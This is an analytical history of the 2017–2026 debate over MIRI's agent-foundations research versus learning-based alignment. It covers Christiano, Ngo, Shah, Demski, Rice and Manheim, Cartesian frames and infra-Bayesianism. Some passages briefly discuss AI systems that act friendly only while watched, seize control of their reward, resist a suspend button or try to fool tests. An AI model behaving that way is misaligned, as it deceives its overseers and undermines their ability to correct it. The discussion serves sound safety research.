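Steinhardt asked whether the point about scrutiny could also count in Christiano's favour, since Christiano had also spent far fewer words defending his approach than MIRI had. Christiano added that his plan was concrete enough to criticise easily, because he was already writing code for it. Dewey found the case for Christiano's work more solid than the case for HRAD, even though Christiano was the only person making it. This is a fair reply about the quality of the arguments, but a clear argument can still have a flaw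 that nobody has found yet.

Dai's other main rejoinder was about competition. If the people overseeing an AI system forbid a powerful technique because they can't tell whether it is safe, a less cautious rival could use it to build a more capable system. The careful developers could still judge their own system's decisions, but their system may no longer matter much. Dai wanted supporters of having AI learn to reason from humans to explain how they would avoid this. He thought HRAD might help by drawing mainstream AI research away from opaque designs.

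Christiano would have preferred aligned systems that could keep up with unaligned ones, but said his approach didn't strictly require this. He thought a fair comparison should be based on how hard it would be to reach the same goal with each approach. Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to make safe systems competitive, and that the only answer was for careful developers to stay ahead. Krueger thought HRAD had the same problem as Christiano's plan, and looked to global coordination to solve it. So competition is a serious problem for Christiano's plan, but it isn't clearly a reason to prefer HRAD.

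### HRAD as a way to define problems

Krueger also thought Dewey was comparing two different kinds of work. In his view, HRAD is more about defining problems than solving them, so it doesn't really compete with learning to reason from humans. He said the usual picture, in which an agent receives rewards from a separate environment, is a leaky abstraction, and he thought MIRI had done the best job of identifying the problems that could result.

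The best defence of HRAD against Dewey's objections seems to be that idealised models can reveal problems even if nobody can describe a neural network with axioms. For example, a researcher can use such a model to discover that a reward-seeking system might seize control of its reward. But this defence gives the theory a smaller role, because developers could take the resulting list of problems and look for each one by other means, without a complete account of good reasoning.

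Krueger suggested that the order of work might matter too, because learning to reason from humans could produce AI systems that are useful but not yet superhuman, and these might make much faster progress on HRAD than MIRI could. He asked whether Dewey thought that nobody needed to solve HRAD's problems, or only that learning from humans was the quickest way to solve them.

### MIRI's doubts about the easier routes

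MIRI did not think it had overlooked a safe alternative in learning to reason from humans. In the summary that Bensinger quoted in July 2017, Christiano gave his overall approach roughly a 50-50 chance of being workable at all, and thought MIRI's answer to whether it could work was "obviously not". He wanted researchers to try the easy approaches extensively before asking everyone to support a "crazy hard approach".

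Bensinger disputed which approaches were the easy ones. He expected an average game theorist to find MIRI's framework of goals and rewards much less strange than a plan in which each AI system helps to train a smarter one. Soares and others at MIRI were sceptical of the subtle arguments that such a plan might turn out to be easy. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from October 2016, warns that alignment could easily prove many times harder than building AI.

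The disagreement was still unresolved two years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano said that MIRI thought his proposals only obscured the core difficulties of alignment, while he wasn't yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed. He put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. In his experience, most cleanly stated problems about algorithms turn out to be either impossible or solvable without enormous effort, so he didn't think the lack of a solution so far showed that alignment was intractable.

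Christiano also answered MIRI's analogy with evolution. He thought that if people tried, they could probably breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile. But a breeder judges temperament by behaviour, and a clever enough animal might learn to act friendly while the breeder was watching. Christiano said he would take it as evidence for MIRI's fears if an AI system did something like this despite modest efforts to prevent it.

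## 2018–2022: whether an imprecise theory would be enough

Dewey had doubted that anyone could apply HRAD's axioms to a real system. Over the next few years, critics instead suggested that good reasoning might have no precise theory, and that MIRI could hope for a rough one at most.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was sceptical of agent foundations, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is roughly how well an organism is suited to leaving descendants. Little in biology makes sense without it, but no biologist can write down a short equation for a beetle's fitness, because a full account would have to describe the beetle's genes, its body and everything around it. Ngo called the view that intelligence is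 more like momentum "realism about rationality".

He thought realism made certain ideas seem natural, though he didn't say they were all false. One was that there is an ideal decision theory. Another was that a given body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He was fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world, but less so about using it to describe thought, because human and animal minds are messy and so are neural networks, the closest copy anyone had built. People can think about many things that evolution never prepared them for, but that needn't mean a simple principle underlies thought. An animal can also thrive somewhere its ancestors never lived, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

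One commenter defended realism with an example from astronomy. People who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but their successors found the true rule. Anyone who thought nature was too complicated for such rules had no reason to keep looking. The reply was that planets are an unusually easy case, and that people who study what makes startups succeed would probably learn more from experiments than from elegant equations.

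Another commenter argued that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. More complicated methods take about n^2.8, and still more complicated ones about n^2.4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes a billion steps and the n^2.8 method about 250 million. A very capable reasoner might be messy for the same reason. The counterargument was that a theory may only need to show what is possible in a reasonable amount of time, which the simple method already does.

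Kosoy thought the comparison with fitness was wrong to begin with, since biologists use mathematical models of evolution all the time. The Price equation, which also came up in the discussion, is a good example. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait exactly, it reads:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and number of offspring ÷ average number of offspring

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, and the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. The covariance between height and number of offspring is 5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average height rises by 2.5 cm, from 15 to 17.5. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why tall plants leave more offspring, which somebody has to find out separately. So a concept can be very hard to measure and still belong to a precise theory, which makes fitness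 a poor example of what Ngo was worried about.

### Demski's answer

In a 2018 comment that Rice and Manheim quote, Demski said he didn't believe in one true rationality, one true decision theory or even one true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused after giving up those ideas, and he thought AI safety work looked fairly hopeless while people were so confused about the things that words like "intelligence" and "agency" describe.

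In early 2020 he went further and said that Ngo's question might have made the discussion worse by persuading people that they disagreed about realism. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this hardly mattered, because biologists find fitness important without worrying much about how real it is. In his version of the analogy, MIRI was telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics were replying that biologists don't need to know about evolution.

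Daniel Filan, a researcher and former MIRI intern, thought the theory's precision mattered. He expected a theory of reasoning with limited computing power to be about as neat as the theory of electromagnetism. If theories of rationality could only be about as precise as theories of liberalism, or of why the industrial revolution started in England, he would be less interested in AIXI and more interested in experiments on deep learning. Demski agreed that it would make a big difference if theories of rationality were that vague. Demski's work did not need a theory as precise as that of momentum, but it did need one considerably more precise than those of political philosophy.

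Ngo found Demski's criticism helpful and restated his doubt. He had thought MIRI was studying how intelligence works, and now saw that it was first asking what intelligence is. Physicists learned a lot about circuits from voltage, current and resistance before they knew that electricity was a flow of electrons, but they needed to know about electrons to explain some puzzling cases. Ngo still objected that MIRI mostly looked for the answer in extreme cases, such as reasoners with unlimited computing power. Some concepts stop making sense in such cases. One animal can be fitter than another, but it's hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be, and perfect rationality might be no better defined.

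Demski replied that MIRI had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Ngo thought this would achieve little if the ideal was incoherent. Logical induction partly supports both of them. It deals with limited reasoners, as Demski wanted, but its guarantees hold only in the long run, where Ngo expected trouble. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo has since said that the principles of agency are "scale-free", though he hopes to learn about them partly from economics, sociology and politics.

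### Shah's objection about levels

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, made the objection that most influenced the later debate. He agreed that people could learn more about ideal reasoning, and somewhat agreed that this would help them build AI systems they understood better. But he didn't think it would happen in time to affect real systems.

He also argued, by comparison with biology, that although what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, a scientist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one.

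Shah thought rough theories had some use. A doctor who knows roughly how evolution works can see that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. The conclusion is only one step from the theory, and the doctor can explain it in a sentence. A search engine, by contrast, depends on logic gates but has too many layers above them for anyone to explain it in terms of gates alone. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't think about how the machine adds numbers, and the people who designed the adding circuits didn't have to think about search. Each layer can ignore the details of the layer below because that layer almost always does exactly what it should. Shah thought people could stack layers like this only on a very precise theory.

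One commenter objected that people have built successful companies on rough theories of management, and rich and powerful countries on rough theories of liberty. Shah accepted the examples but said that the companies and countries were only one level above the theories. He thought a real AGI would be at least two levels above anything MIRI worked on. As he understood the plan, MIRI's theory would change how researchers do machine learning, and better machine learning would produce a safe AGI:

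theory of good reasoning → machine learning → AGI

He admitted that these aren't quite layers of abstraction like the ones in a computer, but thought the same principle applied. He also thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to reach that far. He was more hopeful about equally rough ideas in machine learning safety because they are about the systems people build. He said his confidence in all this was weak.

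A rough theory can stay reliable for more or fewer than two steps, depending on how rough it is. Suppose each step away from the theory gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the steps fail independently. The answer is then right 64% of the time after two steps (0.8 × 0.8) and 41% after four. If each step is right 95% of the time, the answer is still right 90% of the time after two. So Shah's objection depends on both how rough the theory is and how many steps are needed, and nobody had an estimate of either.

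Demski pointed out that biologists had already built on the concept of fitness. The substantial theory of kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives, depends on it. Shah said he had been ignoring work of that kind, and agreed that the discussion would have been clearer without fitness as the example.

Demski also thought Shah misunderstood how people become confident that something is safe. Security engineers, who don't usually have an exact model of the attacker, look for an argument that needs only a few assumptions, each very likely. A shop that never stores its customers' card numbers can't lose them in a break-in, however clever the attacker is. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a rough theory of rationality would leave developers unsure whether those assumptions hold. Shah seems right about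 trained networks, because it's much harder to look through a network for a bad goal than to look through the shop's database for card numbers.

Shah conceded that even a rough theory becomes more valuable if AI improves very suddenly. Doctors would probably have discovered antibiotic resistance without knowing about evolution, but later and after more deaths. He still wasn't convinced that MIRI had the right strategy.

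### What precision is for

In June 2020, Issa Rice (riceissa, 2020) turned Shah's objection into a definition in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. The post calls a theory precise if it still works two or more levels away, and imprecise if it works at most one level away.

Manheim, who later wrote a paper with Rice, liked the post but thought the definition was wrong. He argued that every extra level makes predictions worse, however good the theory is, and that precise theories are better because people can work out how much worse the predictions get.

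Momentum itself is a good example. Newton's formula, mass times velocity, is slightly wrong, and relativity tells engineers by how much. At everyday speeds the error, as a fraction of the total, is about

velocity² ÷ (2 × speed of light²)

For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the relativistic correction is about five parts in a quadrillion, so a car designer can ignore it. The same formula shows that the correction is too large for the designer of a particle accelerator to ignore.

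Manheim's own example was economics. Psychologists have more accurate accounts of how people behave than the economist's model of a perfectly rational shopper. But economists can't say how the errors in those accounts add up across a whole market. They have some idea how wrong the rational model is, so they are often better off using it even though they know it is false.

Another commenter had already made a similar point about computers. A computer still works when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for a certain number of failures. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever come with useful limits on its errors. Theories of how well deep learning copes with new data had no such limits, except in special cases that had little to do with its main successes.

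Manheim's correction improves Shah's objection by replacing a count of levels, which people can draw however they like, with the more useful test of whether anyone can measure what goes wrong between the theory and the system. By that test, a fairly rough theory might be enough if developers could measure how far a trained network departs from the ideal.

### Three cases for HRAD

Rice mainly complained that nobody seemed sure what they were disagreeing about. Rice understood the pro-HRAD side to believe that this is the most important kind of technical alignment research, and that people are "pretty much screwed" if they neglect it. The anti-HRAD side holds that it is significantly less promising than work on machine learning systems, such as iterated amplification. Rice deliberately left out the intermediate view that HRAD is interesting and worth some effort.

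Rice found three different cases for the strong view:

- Becoming less confused about things like counterfactuals and logical uncertainty will help AGI builders to avoid, find and fix safety problems. The result needn't be a precise theory, or even a finished one.
- A precise theory will let people build an agent from the ground up, and be confident that it is aligned because they understand how it reasons. They don't have to use whatever methods are popular at the time.
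- A precise theory will let people take any agent, including one that somebody else trained as a black box, and predict roughly what it will do.

Demski drew the distinction between building rational agents and predicting their behavior. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people who fully understood rationality could build a rational agent out of almost anything ("toothpicks and rubber bands", in the version that Rice and Manheim quote). But he expected attempts to understand how rational agents behave in general to give much rougher results, since nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn in a complicated situation. He thought Ngo might have heard MIRI's researchers claim they could build such an agent and assumed they were also claiming they could predict how rational agents in general behave.

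The builder needs only one system that people understand well enough to predict, while the predictor needs every system to be that well understood. A comment under Ngo's original post uses flight to illustrate how much easier the builder's task might be. A full explanation of how birds fly is extremely complicated, but engineers needed very little of it to make aircraft that are faster than birds, carry more, and are in some ways simpler and more reliable.

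One reader of the later paper thought prediction was a different task from building, not just a harder version of it. For example, writing a perfect chess program is different from describing how an arbitrary program plays, and a person could attempt the description without knowing the rules of chess. This is a fair point, especially if a rough description is enough.

### Rice's formula

Rice combined the three cases into one statement. With letters added, the pro-HRAD position is

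A and (B or (C and D) or E)

where

- A: work on making machine learning safe is not promising
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality
- D: people can use that precise theory to help align AGI
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts any agent.

Take someone who has given up on machine learning safety (A is true) and thinks a rough theory won't help (B is false). This person expects mathematicians to find a precise theory (C is true), but not one that anybody could apply (D is false), and doesn't believe in a theory that predicts every agent (E is false). The formula gives

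true and (false or (true and false) or false) = false

so this person should reject the strong case for HRAD. Now change one answer at a time. Changing B, D or E makes the whole statement true. Changing A or C makes no difference. An opponent who wants to win this person over should therefore talk about whether rough theories help or whether people can apply precise ones. It would be a waste of time to argue about whether a precise theory exists, although that is what the debate about momentum and fitness was mostly about.

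Someone who thinks A is false can ignore the rest of the formula. Dewey was probably close to this position, since he put a 75% chance on other research looking more promising than HRAD. Shah's objection about levels applies to B and C instead.

The formula covers whether people could use a precise theory of rationality, but not whether they could use a theory that predicts any agent, which might be far too slow to run. And B is only the claim that a rough theory would help, not that MIRI's kind of research is the best way to get one. The formula therefore doesn't capture Ngo's position in his reply to Rice. He was very excited about becoming less confused and happy to settle for an imprecise theory, but he wanted researchers to get there with more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic.

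### Which cases people accepted

Bensinger thought the first two cases sounded roughly right, though he hadn't checked with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how to achieve aligned AGI. In his version, mathematics improves people's understanding of reasoning and therefore their informal descriptions of it, partly by showing them that they were using the wrong concepts. He didn't think anyone could have a theory that predicts every agent during the critical period when AGI is new.

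Unlike the other commenters, John Wentworth said he was mainly working towards such a theory, and he expected that the problem could be solved directly. He thought this case for HRAD-style research was true and was enough to make the research the top priority, but that the research could be the top priority without it.

Kosoy thought predicting every agent was too ambitious. She cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can correctly answer a nontrivial question about what programs do in every case. She preferred to rank theoretical work by how strong a guarantee it could give. The best outcome would be a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm meets the definition or evidence as strong as cryptographers have that their codes are secure. Failing that, people could prove the result for an algorithm too slow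 to use and argue that the practical one is similar enough. The weakest plan she listed was exact models of every way a system might fail, with informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them. She thought a sane civilisation would wait for the strongest guarantee, but ours should use the best plan available when rival projects become too dangerous to ignore.

Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about HRAD because they are all directly about the AI system that people will eventually build. Kosoy answered that her plans draw on HRAD's topics. For example, an AI system has to translate its user's knowledge into terms that make sense from its own point of view, and she thought counterfactuals were important for this.

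Another commenter thought Rice had left out a reason for working on HRAD. Suppose mainstream AI researchers will do some of the work needed to align AGI before it arrives, but not all of it. If HRAD is part of the remaining work, it could be an overwhelming priority even if it is far from enough to build an aligned agent. This seems right, and it makes the strong view easier to defend, but someone still has to show that HRAD is part of the remaining work.

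### The 2022 paper

Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper in 2022 and added the modest case that Rice had set aside. This case, which they call incidental utility, is that HRAD has some value for safety whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Their example is Wei Dai, who thought that studying decision theory would help people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. But Dai also worried that this kind of research could speed up AI capabilities more than safety, and gave that as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory.

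The paper treats building from the ground up and predicting any agent as special cases of deconfusion, since a precise theory of either kind would also make people less confused. It also adds a new condition to the front of the formula, that AI safety matters. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this condition because he thinks people clever enough to build an advanced AI would also test it, and an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe would understand what its instructions meant.

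Wentworth also clarified what he meant by prediction. In principle, physicists could calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they can't predict much of interest without statistical mechanics, which describes huge numbers of particles at once. He wanted a theory that was predictive in roughly this way. This is a more modest goal than building a machine that can predict what any program will do, and Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle to it.

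The paper kept the definition of precision that Manheim had criticised, and it made the main claim stronger. Rice had written in the post that people are likely to get alignment wrong if they stay confused, but in the paper the deconfusion case is that there is "no hope" of aligning AI systems. Soares had said only that alignment would be much harder, so refuting the paper's version doesn't necessarily refute his. Rice and Manheim did not try to settle the dispute, but they reported wide agreement that several approaches to AI safety are worth pursuing at once.

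### What the 2017 argument needs

The 2017 argument is about what developers can tell without a theory, so it needs the deconfusion case. It doesn't require anyone to build an agent from the ground up, since the theory is only for judging designs. The theory also doesn't have to predict every possible agent, since developers only have to judge their own system.

However, that system doesn't fit neatly into Rice's scheme. People who build an agent from scratch can choose one they understand, but developers with a learned system have to judge whatever training produced. They need a theory that applies to their particular network, which is less than Wentworth wanted but more than general clarity about counterfactuals.

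Shah's objection is weakest where developers are judging proposals. He himself made an exception for one piece of deconfusion, the discovery of what is wrong with saying that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI. He thought this discovery was important and that his objection didn't apply to it, because it is directly about AI safety and so only one level away. The flaw Soares found in the proposal for a suspend button is similar. An imprecise theory could be enough to find many more mistakes like these.

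The objection is much stronger when developers want to trust a trained system. They have to connect an account of good reasoning to what the network computes, and then predict from that what it will do in untested situations. A rough theory could easily go wrong at either step, and by Manheim's standard the developers would also need to know how wrong, which nobody could tell them in 2020.

But even if Shah is right about trained systems, he hasn't refuted the 2017 argument. The argument is that developers can't judge a learned system well without a theory of good reasoning, and Shah's claim is that the theory wouldn't help them much. These could both be true, in which case developers can't judge the system well with or without the theory. Demski held a similar view. Like Shah, he doubted that the theory would arrive in time to affect real systems, but he was so pessimistic about managing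 without it that he worked on the assumption that it would. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that developers can judge a trained system well in some other way.

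## 2018–2026: what the theory programme produced

The theory of good reasoning that the 2017 argument calls for can help AGI builders judge their designs only if somebody works it out before they build AGI. In November 2018, Soares still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough basic confusion and pass on what it had learned before developers needed it (*2018 Update*).

### The case for deconfusion

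To illustrate deconfusion, Soares recalled being confused at age ten about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

Georg Cantor and others later worked out that two infinite collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. If someone adds eight names to the top of an endless list, every old name moves down eight places and none is lost, so the new list pairs off with the old one. The child's calculation goes wrong at the subtraction, which has no single answer for infinite sizes. Soares at 20 was no better at mathematics than the experts of 1700, but he had learned concepts they lacked.

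Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that anyone could learn. Soares hoped MIRI could do the same for alignment, though he thought it was still at the notebook stage. Most of his colleagues didn't expect alignment to condense nearly as well as electromagnetism had.

Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who used intuition to do useful work in calculus about 1,900 years before Newton and Leibniz. His case also shows how long it can take to develop a theory.

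Conversations about AI risk had already improved. Soares recalled that in 1998 even serious people said things like "we could just unplug it", or that the economy was already superintelligent. Twenty years later, a teenager could avoid these mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This is MIRI's best example for the 2017 argument, because it made people better at judging proposals without any formal theory.

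Some dangers begin only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo reasons about a Go board, so nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. But Soares also couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require correct physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about forests they believed were full of spirits. Yet it's unclear why their picture of the forest counts as a small model of reality when a chessboard doesn't. Without an answer, developers wouldn't know exactly what to look for to tell whether a trained network was reasoning about the real world.

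Soares acknowledged that machine learning researchers didn't use logical induction, and said they weren't supposed to. He was excited because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. He admitted that other people would have to recognise this sort of progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. This is awkward for MIRI, which had complained that alignment researchers couldn't measure their progress, but couldn't offer outsiders a good way to measure its own.

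### A map of the gaps

*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant first published in 2018, is the best guide to what MIRI still didn't understand. It reorganises the older research agenda around Emmy, an imagined agent who is part of the world she reasons about, and adds the problem of how she can stop her own parts from pursuing different goals.

The old problem of handing work to a smarter agent includes one that anybody who judges AI designs will face. Suppose developers test many designs and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is partly quality and partly luck, and the winner has probably had more than its share of luck. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, then, measuring everything from the average,

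expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of luck)

When luck affects scores as much as quality does, a design that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. Statisticians can correct for this, but it is much harder to correct for a test that works on ordinary designs and fails on extreme ones, or for a system that is trying to fool the test.

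Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called a quantilizer, which Taylor had proposed earlier. It starts with a collection of plans that people mostly trust, such as plans a human might write, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top 1% instead of taking the best. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole collection. So if one plan in a million is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000.

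That guarantee holds even if nobody understands the score, but it requires a collection of plans that people already have reason to trust. It also weakens as the system makes more choices. A system that makes 10,000 such choices could have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

### Cartesian frames

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) names two frameworks as the institute's most interesting public work of the year. One is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and everything else.

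Garrabrant starts with all the ways the world could turn out. A frame divides responsibility for the outcome between an agent and its environment. It lists the agent's options and the environment's options, and says which world results from each pair. Here is a frame for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
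| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Carry only when dry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

The agent controls a fact if, whatever the environment does, one of its options makes the fact true and another makes it false. In this example, it controls whether it has an umbrella. The agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that works like the first when the fact is true and like the second when the fact is false. In this example, it observes whether it is raining. If the bottom two rows were removed, it would no longer observe this, because it couldn't act differently in different weather.

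An agent can't both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it would have an option that makes the fact false if it is true and true if it is false, which is a contradiction. This is relevant to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent goes wrong by treating its own choice as something it can find out in advance. MIRI says that Garrabrant's work pays special attention to how such problems arise when agents act on predictions or proofs about themselves.

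The framework makes "control" and "observe" precise, which is the kind of deconfusion MIRI wanted. But to apply it to a trained network, a developer first has to fill in the table. A network that always gives the same answer to the same question has, in one sense, only one option, so its table has only one row. The definitions don't determine what else the network "could" have done, so the developer has to decide.

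### Infra-Bayesianism

The other framework, Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, addresses the problem that an agent is smaller than its world. A Bayesian reasoner normally assumes that one of its hypotheses is true. If the world is too complicated for any of them to be true, the usual guarantees no longer apply.

Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a partial description, such as "every second bit in this sequence is a 1", which says nothing about the other bits. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the gaps. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

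the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set

Suppose the agent can bet $1 at even odds on each bit, or pass. If it bets on 1 every time, the worst case is that every unpredictable bit is a 0, so its wins and losses cancel out. If it bets only on the predictable bits, it makes an average of 50 cents a round whatever the others turn out to be. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore passes on the bits it can't predict.

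The guarantee is only as good as the partial description, but the description needn't cover everything. An agent can therefore reason well about part of a world that is too big for it, which the agents of MIRI's 2014 agenda couldn't do. The drawback is that the agent is cautious. If 90% of the other bits are 1s, it passes up many good bets until it has a hypothesis that includes this pattern.

MIRI thought infra-Bayesianism might also apply to decision theory and to agents that reason about themselves, and Kosoy hoped it would let researchers use learning theory on problems it had seemed unable to handle. MIRI's account explains the purpose of both frameworks but gives no example of anyone using either to judge a trained model. To use infra-Bayesianism that way, developers would need to find out which partial descriptions a network relies on, and whether it becomes cautious in situations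 those descriptions don't cover.

### Undisclosed research and MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017 MIRI also began more ambitious lines of research alongside its agent foundations agenda, and Soares described them in the 2018 update. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent that would be about as widely applicable but transparent from the start. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, and didn't expect it to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like those of then-current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

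MIRI kept most of this work private because a theory of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits, keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nobody could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. Soares acknowledged that secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge the work.

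In December 2020 Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory behind the project. MIRI was no more hopeful about most other people's proposals.

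This was a verdict on the undisclosed project, and MIRI was still publishing and praising work in agent foundations. But the verdict matters for the 2017 argument because Soares had hoped that people who understood good reasoning could build systems whose reasoning was transparent. Without a working alternative to gradient descent, developers have to judge learned systems instead. Soares had written in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the benefit of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems.

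For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI described public communication and policy as its new top priority, though it still supported some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In December MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up new teams for this strategy and had just over two years of reserves, more than usual for when it asked for donations.

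A year later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee wrote about the agent foundations team in the past tense. Speaking personally, the employee called it "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. That is a fair claim, but in 2018 Soares had hoped for more than influence on discussions.

MIRI's account is that people needed the theory and didn't get it in time, while its critics would say that nobody needed it. The absence of a finished theory fits both accounts, and it doesn't show whether such a theory would have worked. Rapid progress in AI doesn't settle the matter either, because Soares's claim was about aligning AGI, not building it.

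### Neither mathematics nor science

People outside MIRI continued agent foundations research, and some tried to explain what sort of work it is. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says he studies agents, which exist in the real world, by almost entirely mathematical methods. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans to run, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

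He has two reasons for not experimenting. The first is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. Current models, he thinks, don't display the phenomenon. The second is that he believes people already have the information they need and have failed to understand it, just as the axioms of mathematics already settle whether a conjecture is true. His example is the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out without inventing the transistor if they had believed the world depended on it.

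In a long reply, a reader who doesn't work in AI safety argued that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people overlook this because they only hear about the exceptions. The reader suggested that Altair could test his ideas on humans, who are generally intelligent and behave like agents some of the time, or on AI models, which are cheap to run. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the reader asked, why trust it about the first powerful AI? The reader also quoted Soares's own prediction that the first artificial minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal, and added that computation may just be unusually easy to formalise.

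Another reader defended armchair work with examples from Galileo and Einstein, and pointed out that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The critic answered that physicists then tested those ideas against observation and rejected the ones that failed.

The critic has the stronger argument about judging trained systems, because only evidence about a given network can show whether Altair's theorems apply to it. Altair more or less accepts this division of labour, saying that other parts of AI safety, such as interpreting existing models, can usefully run experiments because they ask different questions. He thinks the subject of agent foundations lies in the future, but some others in the field also want to study markets, large organisations and language models as partial agents that exist today.

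### Ngo's retrospective and the replies

By 2026, prosaic alignment had won the debate over which research to pursue. Ten years after Christiano's post, Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, called this approach more or less the standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

In 2018 Ngo doubted that intelligence would have a neat theory, but he came to think the field had gone in the wrong direction. In a later retrospective, he called agent foundations the only subfield of alignment that consistently looks for deep scientific progress. According to a reply post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he thinks the biggest mistake was failing to recognise that science advances by developing new concepts.

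In the sequel, *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) grants that Christiano was right about how AI would develop, since people have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he doesn't think it follows that the research strategy was right. He thinks both Christiano and MIRI treated an understanding of intelligence as mainly useful for building an aligned AGI from scratch, and overlooked the possibility that developers could build a neural network without that understanding, gain it later, and use it to align the network. This possibility is now his main reason for being excited about agent foundations.

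It fits the 2017 argument better than MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent does, because it is about existing systems. For now it is a hope about what the theory could do, and Shah's objection about the gap between the theory and a real system applies to it.

An early contributor to the field, whose main result on cooperation between programs appears in one of its papers, was less excited. They saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems that companies are now developing, and called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another reader doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he conceded that some fields never become simple. Someone else pointed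 out that very few people had seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning.

Wei Dai thought Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai said MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo answered that the plan's first step was to solve the theory, so when MIRI got stuck, it hadn't built anything dangerous.

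How much the theory programme has produced also depends on what counts as part of it. One commenter thought technical safety research had become surprisingly good, and listed promising theoretical work, including game theory for many agents and a causal account of what an agent is. Ngo agreed about the work but counted those two topics as agent foundations. The commenter didn't think any of this work was ready to use in AI systems.

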